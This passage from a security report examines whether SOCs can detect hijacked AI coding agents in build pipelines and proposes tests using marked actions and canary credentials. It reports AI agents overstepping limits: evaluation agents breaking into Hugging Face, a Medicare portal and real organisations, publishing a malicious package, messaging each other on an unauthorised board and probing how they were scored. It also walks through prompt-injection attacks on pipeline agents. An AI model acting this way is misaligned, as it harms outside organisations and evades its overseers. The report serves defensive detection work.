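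Witts reports that the vendors have patched all these vulnerabilities, but Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that companies with similar workflows may still be at risk. Both can be right, because OpenAI's change to its own workflow doesn't alter workflows that customers have written. Neither Witts nor Underhill says whether any vendor's security team noticed Meged's tests while they were running.

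### What the vendors published, and when

A company can fix a flaw in an agent only if it knows about the flaw. Many companies rely on CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue. Scanning tools look up these numbers and report any affected versions they find.

Guan reported the Claude Code flaw in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic paid him in November, raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated a page of its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot finding as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March. When the article appeared, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory for the findings. Other flaws in the same products later received CVE numbers.

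| Date | Development | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | Guan reports the Claude Code flaw, and Anthropic pays him | None |
| April 2026 | Guan publishes, and The Next Web criticises the vendors' silence | None |
| 24 April 2026 | GitHub reviews an advisory for Gemini CLI | None at first |
| 23 June 2026 | Record published for a flaw in Claude Code | CVE-2026-54316 |
| 24 June 2026 | Record published for a flaw in Gemini CLI | CVE-2026-12537 |
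| 16 July 2026 | Record published for a flaw in the Claude Code action | CVE-2026-47751 |

CVE-2026-54316 doesn't address the April complaint. According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), it covers a flaw in which an injected agent could leak data through requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that Claude Code had approved in advance. That is much less than the full set of Claude Code attacks shown at Black Hat. GitLab's advisory database credits Novee with the report, so this is one of Meged's findings, not Guan's. The record rates the flaw's severity 6.0 (medium) and listed no known exploitation when it was published.

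The April advisory for the Gemini CLI flaw, in the open-source vulnerability database OSV (2026), credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and lists version 0.39.1 as the fix. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers versions before 0.39.1 and is dated 24 June. The two entries probably describe the same flaw. If so, a company that searched only by CVE number would have learned of it two months late.

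CVE-2026-47751 is a flaw that let a pull request change settings files before the Claude Code action read them. OSV lists version 1.0.74 of the action as the fix. RyotaK's article of 1 June already recommended the later version 1.0.94, so the fix was available at least six weeks before the CVE record. In that time, companies that updated regularly were protected without knowing they needed to be, and others had no CVE record to prompt them to look for past misuse.

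### AI laboratories' evaluation and training runs

AI laboratories also run agents in automated sequences, but to train and test models rather than to build and release software. A test of hacking ability gives agents a target to attack, so harmful activity is harder to separate from the assigned task. Three sets of incidents from 2026 are still relevant to a SOC because in each case the laboratory built the agents, set their tasks and ran the systems they worked on.

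#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

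METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Much of the activity left records, since METR could count the messages and study the agents' reasoning. The failure was in delivery, attribution or speed. No analyst could have read 70,000 messages during the attack, but there were simpler signs that didn't require reading them. Agents that are supposed to be isolated have no reason to contact one another, and a rule that flags any such contact would be a good example of an alert on an event that should never happen.

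#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. By then, an ordinary company's SOC might have lost several of the records it would need, such as GitHub's Git events and Azure's sign-in records.

#### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on Python's public package index, and the package ran on 15 systems.

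The earliest of these runs was about three months or more before the disclosure. That gap is an upper limit on how long detection took, since Anthropic may have known for some time before it published. The package is the clearest comparison with Cline. In both cases, a public registry recorded the release, and checking that record against the company's list of approved releases could have revealed the problem without access to the agent's log.

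### The cases against the four conditions

The table shows how the conditions for visibility apply to each case. "Not tested" means researchers ran the attack with no SOC known to be watching for it.

| Case | Recorded | Delivered to the defender | Attributed to a run and agent | In time to act | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Yes, in comments, findings or logs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | The researchers |
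| RyotaK | Partly, on GitHub and on Anthropic's servers | Not tested | Difficult, since the App's token looks normal | Not tested | The researcher |
| Black Hat findings | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | The researcher |
| Cline, hijacked agent and stolen token | Yes, in public events and run logs | Only through outsiders | Probably, about three weeks later | No | Adnan Khan |
| Cline, unauthorised release | Yes, in npm's data | Unclear | To a token, with no matching run | After about eight hours | Adnan Khan, according to Plate |
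| HackerBot-Claw and the Claude reviewer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The model refused | Claude |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, at least in large part | Not during the attack, as far as is public | On 20 July | No | Apparently Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | At least in part | By August | By August | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's evaluations | At least in part | By 30 July | By 30 July | No, for the earliest runs | Unclear |

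No SOC in these incidents is known to have spotted a hijacked pipeline agent from its own records and stopped it. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because a company that cancels a suspicious run and replaces one key has little reason to write about it. Cline, by contrast, had to warn everyone who had installed its software.

The public record also omits attacks that nobody noticed. If companies disclosed one of 100 hijacked runs, the record would look the same whether they had quietly stopped 90 of the others and missed nine, or had missed all 99. These cases therefore can't show how often attackers hijack pipeline agents, what share of attacks a SOC catches or how long detection usually takes.

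The known attacks also come from unusually open settings. Because Cline's repository was public, Adnan Khan could read its run logs and Bargury could recover a deleted issue. No outsider could have done either in the invented company's private repository, and only the company's own people could have noticed the failed runs.

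## Testing whether the visibility exists

The invented company can test in advance whether its SOC would notice a hijacked agent by having an agent perform harmless versions of an attacker's actions and checking which ones the SOC sees.

### Why an inventory doesn't answer the question

A list of logging products or a questionnaire asking each team whether it monitors its pipelines can miss a failure of any of the four conditions for visibility, though either takes less effort than a test. The invented company could truthfully answer that it has CloudTrail, even if CloudTrail records no file reads and nobody exports its entries to the SIEM.

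A speaker at a 2026 event held by SANS, a security-training organisation, recalls a search that was futile even though the tool was running and the data was arriving. The speaker says this happens because teams have a log source without knowing what it contains, so they write rules for fields that aren't there.

Two vendors have measured the gap between logging and detection in corporate networks. *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (BetaNews, 2025) reports on a study by CardinalOps of hundreds of working SIEMs. The SIEMs collected enough data to detect more than 90% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but detected only 21%. On average, 13% of their rules could never raise an alert, for reasons such as a missing field. Picus, which simulates attacks on its customers' systems, ran more than 338 million simulations in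 the first half of 2026. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that customers scored 58% for logging the simulated attacks and 14% for raising alerts about them. Both companies sell remedies for the problem, and neither set of figures is specific to pipelines.

A tidy workflow file is weak evidence that the visibility exists. NHI Management Group's *How do teams know if agentic CI/CD controls are actually working?* points out that a run without exceptions may only mean that the agent never tried anything risky.

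### Reconstructing a past run

The easiest test uses a run that has already happened. An organiser from outside the SOC picks a run of the reviewing agent from about two weeks ago, so that any records with a short retention period have expired, and gives an analyst the run identifier. The analyst has an hour to find out what started the run, which commands the agent ran, which credentials and cloud resources it used, and which outside servers it contacted. The analyst can search the SIEM but can't open GitHub's page for the run or ask the developers. Meanwhile, the organiser compiles an answer key from the GitHub page and the developers.

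The organiser then reverses the exercise by giving the analyst one entry from the cloud log and asking for the run and pull request behind it. This is closer to what happens after a real alert, and it quickly exposes a missing session name.

Here too, asking analysts to find something is a better test than asking them what they can see. *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, published by the Western Australian government's SOC (WA SOC), expresses requirements as searches, such as finding an address or domain name across all inbound and outbound traffic. A pipeline version could ask for every request made with a certain token hash, and whether the analyst can produce the list would show whether the visibility exists.

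#### Missing records or missed records

A poor reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that the company needs more logs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, tested how well language models investigate 56 reconstructed attacks in 16.4 million log records. Of the attack actions that the full logs could establish, 70.1% required at least two records. For example, one record might identify the creator of a file only by a process number, and another might link that number to a program. The researchers split the overall result into three parts:

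`K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)`

N is the number of actions in the answer key, and R is the number that the available records can establish. O is the number for which the investigator's searches returned enough evidence, and K is the number that the final report supports with citations.

Suppose the reviewing agent performed 20 actions. The SIEM holds enough records for 14, the analyst's searches return evidence for 10, and the report supports seven. The overall score is 35%, which is 70% × 71% × 70%. Better logging could recover the six actions lost at the start. Better searches could recover the next four, and more careful reports the last three.

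The models did worse than this imaginary analyst. Eleven of them retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the records could establish, and cited enough for 25.0%. The logs were synthetic and the main comparison used ten of the attacks, so the figures don't indicate how human analysts would do, but they are a good reason to give this test to any AI agent that investigates alerts for the SOC.

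When Wang and colleagues left the models with only endpoint records, the share of actions supported by citations fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet 35.5% of the actions that the models had supported with full logs lost that support, although the remaining records could still establish them. A SOC that changes its log sources should therefore compare results action by action, not only in total.

Reconstruction can miss unrecorded actions because the organiser builds the answer key partly from the same records the analyst uses. If nothing recorded the agent reading a secret, the read won't appear in the key or in the analyst's report. Testers have to arrange the actions themselves to know for certain what an agent did.

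### Marked actions in a test repository

In a marked-action test, an agent performs a short list of harmless actions, each containing a unique string, and the testers then search the SIEM for those strings.

#### Preparation

1. The owners of the repository and the cloud account agree to the test in writing, as does the SOC's manager. The testers also check the code platform's and cloud provider's rules on security testing.
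2. The testers create a private repository with dummy code and a cloud role that can read one bucket of made-up orders. They keep real data and production credentials out of both.
3. They copy everything that affects the records from the real job, including the workflow template, the type of runner, the version of the agent, the log settings and the route to the SIEM. If the test account has better logging than the real one, the result is meaningless.
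4. They give every action a new random marker, such as `vt-7f3a-04`, and keep a ledger outside the runner with the marker, run identifier and time of each action.
5. They run the actions from an ordinary script first, to find simple faults in the logging. Then they have the agent perform the same actions from written instructions.
6. Before the job ends, a final step copies the agent's transcript and the sensor's local files to safe storage. The testers can then distinguish a record that never existed from one that the platform deleted with the runner.

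The ledger should include only actions that the testers can confirm at the receiving end, for instance in their own server's log, because an agent may refuse an instruction or carry it out wrongly. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an attack simulation in which all 90 of the agents' attempts to export data went to an address that didn't exist, so the lack of any theft was little evidence about the defence. A missing record can mislead testers in the same way if the agent never performed the action.

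#### Five actions and their expected records

| Marked action | Expected record | Required fields | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts a comment through GitHub's API | Agent's `tool_result` event and GitHub's streamed API request | Command with marker, request path, token hash, run | 2 minutes |
| Agent opens a canary credentials file | Runner sensor's file record | Path, process, parent process, run | 30 seconds |
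| Job exchanges its identity token for the test role | `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` in CloudTrail | Role, token subject, session name, key identifier | 10 minutes |
| Agent reads a canary object in the bucket | `GetObject` in CloudTrail | Bucket, object name, session name, key identifier | 10 minutes |
| Agent sends the marker to a server that the testers own | Sensor's connection record and the proxy's entry | Process, address, domain, allowed or denied, run | 30 seconds |

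Every record also needs the time of the event and the time it reached the SIEM. If a firewall blocks the connection to the testers' server, a log entry for the blocked attempt counts as a pass. *AI Coding Agent Security*, an article by Wise from the agent-security vendor Zenity, recommends collecting this sort of evidence for each threat. If an agent tries to read production credentials, the evidence would be a denied request that the SOC can attribute.

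The time limits are suggestions that allow for the usual delays, and a company should adjust them to the response it has planned. A ten-minute limit is short enough to trace a theft but too long to prevent one. In September, a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr (2026) reported in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* that six machines had stolen 53 planted AWS credentials from a group of decoy servers and tried to use each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it.

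### Canaries

A canary is a planted credential, file or address with no legitimate use, so any use of it is a signal. Bourke and Grzelak (2018) described how to do this with AWS keys. When a thief tries a planted key, the request fails, but AWS logs the failure. A program that searches the log for planted keys then raises an alert with the source address, the client program and the action the thief attempted.

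Tracebit, which sells canaries, has adapted them to pipelines. At the start of a GitHub workflow, its component fetches a new set of short-lived canary credentials and puts them in the credential files, environment variables and runner process memory where malware usually looks. Because each run gets its own credentials, an alert identifies the repository, workflow, job, commit and run, even if a thief uses them from another machine.

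Tracebit demonstrated the canary-key mechanism with a modified copy of the malicious component from the Trivy attack. The copy found the key in the runner's memory and used it. This shows that the mechanism works against that malware, but not how many other credential thieves would use a planted key.

A canary key triggers an alert only when somebody uses it, so the test needs the runner's sensor to detect when the file containing the key is opened. The testers then need to call AWS with the key as a separate marked action. Tracebit warns that CloudTrail doesn't log every API request, so the testers should confirm that their chosen call produces an entry. The alert may also take minutes to arrive, as *Honeypots for AI Agents* reports for one widely used AWS canary.

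A canary helped Grafana Labs detect a real intruder. According to the company's *Canary tokens*, the attacker checked whether a planted AWS key was valid, and the resulting alert was the main sign of the intrusion, which the company's teams contained within minutes. Grafana Labs sends canary alerts to a chat channel and to the staff on call, with automatic escalation. A test should send its alerts the same way, to check that they reach a person as well as the SIEM.

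#### Where to put them

Ghifiardi's experiments suggest that the placement of decoys matters a great deal. In one, a debugging page leaked a real key, and there were decoys elsewhere on the same service. The attacking agent ignored the decoys and used the real key. In a later experiment, a canary replaced the leaked key on the page. The agent used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions, and the defence then blocked the agent.

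Adding the canary prevented no more thefts than closing the leak alone. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place, and in none of the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had closed the leak without adding a canary. The canary's benefit was identifying the attacker. These experiments used small models against one mock service, and a more capable model might recognise the canary. For a pipeline, it seems sensible to remove unnecessary secrets first, then put a canary where a thief would expect to find a secret.

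### Ordinary runs as a control

A detector that raises an alert on every run would get a perfect score for alerts in the marked-action test, so the testers also need normal runs of the same job, with the canaries in place but no marked actions. In these runs the agent reads a change, runs the tests, perhaps fetches the test data, and comments.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows the value of such controls. Canale and Soulis looked for unapproved AI agents on a Windows workstation and paired some of them with a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. They tested two simple rules based on processes and connections. One caught nine of the 12 agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`.

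Control runs also test the assumption behind canaries that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. In one of Ghifiardi's simulations, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a canary it found instead and lost its access. A reviewing agent that can't get a test to pass might try a planted credential just as innocently. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of a canary as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with something easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. In a pipeline, an analyst could cancel the run and read the agent's commands before treating the alert as an attack.

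### Whether anyone notices silence

A loss of telemetry is hard to spot in a pipeline because runners shut down all day long. To check whether the analysts notice one, the testers can stop the runner's sensor halfway through a run, give the agent program a wrong address for the collector, and pause the test account's log export. They should make these changes in the test set-up without telling the analysts.

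The SOC should be alerted within about five minutes of a run's end if the run sent no agent or sensor events, or if its events stopped early. It should be alerted within an hour if the cloud export stops. The code platform records when each run starts and finishes, so the SIEM can use those times to list the runs with missing events. For the cloud export, an hourly count of entries from each source is enough if the source is normally busy. On a quiet account, a scheduled request that should always appear in the log works better.

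Attackers interfere with logs too. Underhill reports that Picus's customers blocked only 1% of simulated attempts to impair the logging of command history. That figure counts only blocked attempts, so the SOCs may have detected others. Log-collection faults caused 41% of the detection-rule failures that Picus found.

A company can also stop an agent from working unrecorded. Wise cites advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, to refuse an agent's action if audit logging fails. In the invented job, the workflow could contact the collector first and start the agent only if the collector responds. A collector outage would then stop every review, which is tolerable, but stopping an urgent release the same way may not be.

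### Scores

The testers mark each action against five conditions in order: recorded, delivered, attributed, timely and alerted on. An action counts towards a condition only if it has met all the earlier ones. If an action leaves several records, the testers judge them together.

Suppose the team extends the basic list to 12 actions. Of these, nine are recorded, seven are delivered, four are attributed, three are timely and two raise an alert.

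| Condition | Actions | Share of 12 | Actions lost at this point | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9 | 75% | Reading a canary from an environment variable, listing the bucket, reading the object | Turn on data-access logging; for the variable, rely on an alert when somebody uses the canary |
| Delivered | 7 | 58% | Creating and deleting a ticket with a connected tool, recorded only in a transcript on the runner | Export the agent's events during the run |
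| Attributed | 4 | 33% | Exchanging the token, asking for a forbidden secret, posting the comment | Put the run identifier in the session name, and report the token's hash |
| Timely | 3 | 25% | Contacting a blocked domain, in a proxy log that reaches the SIEM hourly | Stream the proxy log |
| Alerted on | 2 | 17% | Opening the canary file | Write a rule for it |

The two actions that raised alerts were the use of the canary key and the connection to the testers' server.

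Writing new detection rules would add at most one alert, because only three actions reach the SIEM on time with a run attached. A team that saw only the final score of 17% could miss this. Adding the session name and token hash, both small changes to the workflow, would raise the number of attributed actions from four to seven. Data-access logging would then add the two bucket actions, for a total of nine, because the cloud export and the session name would already be in place.

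The last score shouldn't reach 100%, because posting comments is the reviewing agent's job and an alert for every comment would be useless. The testers should decide before the test which actions warrant an alert, and report any alerts from the control runs alongside the score.

### How many times to repeat the test

An agent given the same instructions can open a file with its built-in tool in one run and with a shell command in the next. The two methods leave different records, and the SOC may see one and miss the other, so a single successful trial is weak evidence that the SOC can reliably see which files an agent opens.

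If the SOC misses an action with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For 20 trials, the formula gives 13.9%, so a SOC that saw the action in all 20 could still be missing about one in seven such actions.

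| Trials without a miss | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 20 trials raises the limit to about 22%. Other methods give slightly different figures. Ghifiardi's upper limit for no successes in 20 trials is 16.1%, because it comes from an approximate interval with two limits instead of one.

Twenty runs of four minutes each take 80 minutes of runner time, and the testers can automate the search for markers. They should calculate the rate for each type of action separately, because five actions in one run may all fail for the same reason.

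The trials also need to be independent. One of the agents in Canale and Soulis' study called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds. Their detector found the agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. A small shift in timing caused this difference, because the scans started at almost the same point in every run. The rights had no effect. When the researchers scanned at random intervals instead, the detector found the agent in 15 of 40 scans. Pipeline testers can avoid this problem by starting runs at random times and varying the wording of the instructions.

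### An unannounced exercise

In the marked-action test, analysts know what to look for. An unannounced exercise tests whether the people on duty notice a hijacked agent among all the other activity and respond well.

Only the SOC's manager, the repository's owner, a lawyer and the testers know about the exercise. They agree when to stop and how the manager will reveal the test before an analyst warns customers, contacts a regulator or shuts down a production system. The exercise again uses the test repository, under a name that doesn't identify it as a test.

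A tester opens a pull request that updates a dummy package, whose changelog contains instructions for the agent to use the canary key and contact the testers' server. If the agent refuses, the testers record the refusal and a scripted step performs the same actions. The testers time how long the SOC takes to receive an alert, open it, identify the run, revoke the credentials and save the evidence. Dehghantanha proposes calculating a similar measure, time to contain, from the agent's traces. The testers' own ledger is a safer source for the starting time because the traces may be incomplete.

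If the SOC responds to one exercise in eight minutes on a Tuesday morning, the company still doesn't know how the SOC would respond on a Sunday night, so it should vary the timing of its exercises.

Uber has published the closest example. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents on the company's laptops and raised an alert during an internal hacking exercise. The attacker connected a custom shell tool to an assistant, then told the assistant to download and run a script, claiming this was to test a sandbox. The system detected the attack by combining the model's reasoning with records of its tool calls.

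Exercises also take analysts' time. Of the alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed in normal operation, 34% were real problems, 49% were false alarms, and 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's security testers. After an exercise, the testers should label the alerts they caused so that nobody later mistakes them for attacks or uses them as examples of normal behaviour.

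### Established frameworks as a source of tests

Security teams have long tested detection in similar ways, and the marked-action test applies the same method to a pipeline agent. In a purple-team exercise, attackers perform a technique while defenders look for it, then they work together to fix the detection and try again. Atomic Red Team, a public library, provides small, ready-made tests, each linked to a technique in ATT&CK.

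ATT&CK has techniques that cover most of the five basic actions. Opening the canary file falls under Unsecured Credentials, the role exchange falls under Valid Accounts, and the object read falls under Data from Cloud Storage. Elastic classifies the attacks its detector looks for in pipeline changes under techniques including Unsecured Credentials and Supply Chain Compromise, but its tests don't cover what an agent does during a run.

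MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. It includes techniques for discovering and modifying an agent's configuration. A team could base another test on these by having the agent add a marked line to its own instruction file. OWASP lists the ten main pipeline risks, including insufficient logging and visibility, and its newer list for AI agents includes hijacked goals and misused tools. The lists help a team choose what to test, but they don't define what counts as passing.

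A technique marked "covered" may also have been tested in only one form. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains that an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with a command, with PowerShell or by editing the registry, among other ways. MITRE now counts these methods separately, so a SOC that detects two of eight known methods has coverage of 2/8. An attacker on a runner can take a secret from a file, an environment variable or another process's memory, or have the agent print it in a comment. If the SOC detects only the file read, its coverage of those four methods is 1/4.

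Feffer adds that a detection should be hard to evade and should distinguish attacks from normal work. A rule that looks for the marker `vt-7f3a` would pass every trial in the marked-action test but catch no attackers. The test should use the SOC's everyday rules and use the markers only for scoring.

### Published results for agents

No study cited here follows a pipeline agent's actions from the runner to an analyst. The closest studies test parts of that process on other systems.

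| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 42 malicious and 260 harmless agent tasks | 28 attacks detected, no false alarms |
| Canale and Soulis | 12 artificial agents on one workstation, five runs each | All detected in most runs, two of them in only three of five |
| Ghifiardi | 20 attacks on a mock service with a canary | Agent identified and blocked in 19 |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models investigating simulated attacks | Enough evidence retrieved for 44.3% of recoverable actions |

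Uber's benchmark is the most relevant to detecting hijacked agents. Its average obscures large differences between attack types. The system found all five attacks that bypassed security controls but only one of five that abused permissions. It raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but by the formula above, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, more than 100 times what would be acceptable in a busy pipeline.

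Uber's sensor would also need changes before it could monitor short-lived runners. It collects the agents' local files only once an hour, which is usually too late for a four-minute run. Li and colleagues found that even on laptops, credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber responded by adding a check that blocks prompts containing secrets before the agent sends them.

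### What a pass does not prove

A pass shows only that the SOC can see the actions the testers chose. Their agent opened a known file and sent an unencoded string to a server they owned. An attacker might encode the secret, split it into pieces or post it through a service the agent is allowed to use, and the SOC could miss all three. Adding one of these variations to each new round would make the test harder to pass by accident.

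A test result applies only to the configuration on the day of the test. A new version of the agent can rename a field, and a developer can remove the line that sets the session name. The scripted version of the five actions can run every night, which would catch many such faults within a day. Changes to the model, the agent program or the runner require another full set of trials with the agent itself.

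After a repair, the team should test with cases it hasn't seen before. Canale and Soulis used two kinds of failure to correct their detector, then included the same cases in its final score, which they acknowledge made the detector look better than it was. A team that adjusts a rule until it catches one particular marked action can likewise overestimate how well the rule works.

Passing the test also does not mean that no attacker is already inside, since the testers looked only for their own markers. To look for earlier misuse, the SOC has to search its stored records for signs such as a job's token being used after the job ended. It can search only as far back as those records go.

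## How many organisations have this visibility, and why most do not

Estimates of how many organisations can see what their AI agents do come mainly from surveys in which executives and security staff describe their own companies, without any test of their answers. The share claiming good visibility ranges from 12.5% to 68%, depending on the question. None of the surveys examined here reports a question about what the SOC can see during a pipeline run.

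### What the surveys measured

The survey question closest to a SOC's needs is how long it would take to determine every action that a specific agent took yesterday. Salt Security, which sells protection for APIs and AI agents, asked this for its *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). Only 15.7% of respondents said they could do it in minutes, while 64.5% would need hours or days of manual work. Salt also reports that 12.5% can consistently trace an agent's path from instruction to outcome across all their agents. The time estimates are more reliable from analysts who have tried to reconstruct a day of an agent's work than from executives who haven't and are guessing.

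Drawing on Salt's earlier survey, Schwake (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, reports that 48.9% of organisations are "essentially blind to non-human traffic" and so can't monitor their agents. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because non-human traffic also includes every backup script and payment system that calls an API. A company could miss most of that traffic and still log its few agents carefully. Salt Security's *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026) reports from the same survey that 24% have a fully automated inventory of their APIs, which shows which APIs exist but not which agent called them.

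The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran two surveys for companies that sell agent security. In the one for Token Security, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. The Alliance treats these results as contradictory, and at least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 150%. But a company has to search for unknown agents to find them, and one that searches will find some. These discoveries also concern which agents exist, whereas a SOC needs to know what they do. The survey's summary, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), more usefully reports that monitoring is largely periodic at 59% of organisations. A periodic check would miss most four-minute runs while they were in progress.

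In the survey for Zenity, organisations took hours or days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Only 16% had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or none. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, got a similar result when it surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours or more.

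Slow detection is the most consistent finding in these surveys. It appears in the results for Salt, Zenity and Cequence, although the questions and respondents differed. A SOC that needs hours to detect a problem won't stop a pipeline run that finishes sooner.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents, published two often-repeated figures. Gravitee (2026) reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past 12 months, and that 47% of agents are neither actively monitored nor secured. The 47% is a share of agents, so it doesn't show how many companies lack monitoring. Gravitee's announcement refers to 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, but the news outlet VentureBeat describes a Gravitee survey of 919 executives and practitioners. These may be two groups or two stages of the research.

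VentureBeat also ran its own survey, mostly about priorities and spending, in three waves between January and March 2026. The share of respondents who ranked auditability as a top concern went from 50% to 28% to 65%, and VentureBeat attributed the final rise to teams realising they had no forensic trail. The third wave had only 20 respondents, so 65% means 13 people. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 85%, and VentureBeat calls that wave directional. *The agent security gap*, also from VentureBeat, describes a later wave of 107 respondents, of whom 54% reported an incident or a near-miss. VentureBeat acknowledges that the respondents selected themselves.

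BlueFlag's research is the closest to software development. According to Help Net Security, BlueFlag says that 83% of organisations run coding agents that nobody formally approved, and that at more than one in five, an autonomous agent has merged code without human involvement. BlueFlag announced the figures alongside a product and gave no sample size or method, so they are weak evidence.

### Where the 21% figure comes from

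In April 2026, VentureBeat wrote that only 21% of organisations have runtime visibility into what their agents are doing. The figure appears in a paragraph about Gravitee's survey, and OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* repeated that paragraph almost word for word. But the same percentage had been attributed to a different survey since December 2025.

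The likeliest origin is Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), based on answers from more than 100 security leaders and architects. Akto sells security for AI agents. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) covered the report when it came out. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) described a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium that contained the same percentage, without naming the survey behind it. A vendor page, Agent Gate's *80% of Organizations Report Risky AI Agent Behaviors* (2026), credited the number to the Cloud Security Alliance. The wording changed along the way:

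| Source | What 21% are said to have |
|---|---|
| Akto, report page | An up-to-date inventory of AI agents and MCP connections |
| Akto, press release | Full visibility into agent actions, tool calls or data access |
| Digital Commerce 360 | Complete visibility across behaviours, permissions, tool usage or data access |
| AIUC-1 briefing | Complete visibility into permissions, tool usage or data access patterns |
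| VentureBeat | Runtime visibility into what their agents are doing |

Akto's report page and *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*, a summary by its chief of staff, Vineet (2025), both describe the 21% as organisations with an up-to-date inventory of their agents, so the original question was probably about an inventory. Akto's press release instead describes the result as visibility. BriefGlance's *The AI Blind Spot* (2025) then reported that 79% lack full visibility and that Akto had surveyed "hundreds" of leaders. A company can have a complete inventory of its agents without any record of what they did.

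It is less clear how the figure came to be attributed to Gravitee. VentureBeat may have taken it from the AIUC-1 briefing, since its article and Help Net Security's also report the same two results from a study of attacks on AI models. Or VentureBeat may have confused the figure with Gravitee's finding that 21.9% of teams treat agents as having their own identities. Gravitee may also have asked about runtime visibility and got the same figure by coincidence. The attribution is unconfirmed, and the 21% is not safe to cite as a measure of runtime visibility without the original question.

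Akto's survey contains a better measure. Vineet reports that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. This figure is self-reported, and with only 100 respondents, sampling error alone would give a range of about 28% to 48%, even if Akto had chosen them at random.

### How far to trust the answers

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured, and a vendor that found excellent visibility would have little reason to publish the result. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the research the firm sees finds a gap between deploying agents and securing them. Much of that research comes from companies with the same interest, so the repeated finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Osterman considers visibility essential, but only a first step.

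One vendor, NeuralTrust, published enough detail for readers to check its claims. Its report, *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), has almost the same title as Gravitee's but very different results. According to the executive summary, 72% of enterprises have implemented or are scaling agents, but in the survey responses, 10% had fully deployed them and 4% were scaling them across departments. The summary also gives two figures for the share of enterprises that monitor agents' activity, 65% and 42%. The 42% matches the responses to the survey question on security capabilities, so it is the safer figure.

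| Survey | When respondents answered | Respondents | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token | January 2026 | 418 | Identity security for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | Agent security and governance |
| Salt, first half of 2026 | Early 2026 | 327 | API and agent security |
| Salt, second half of 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | API and agent security |
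| Gravitee | Not stated | 750 or 919 | API and agent management |
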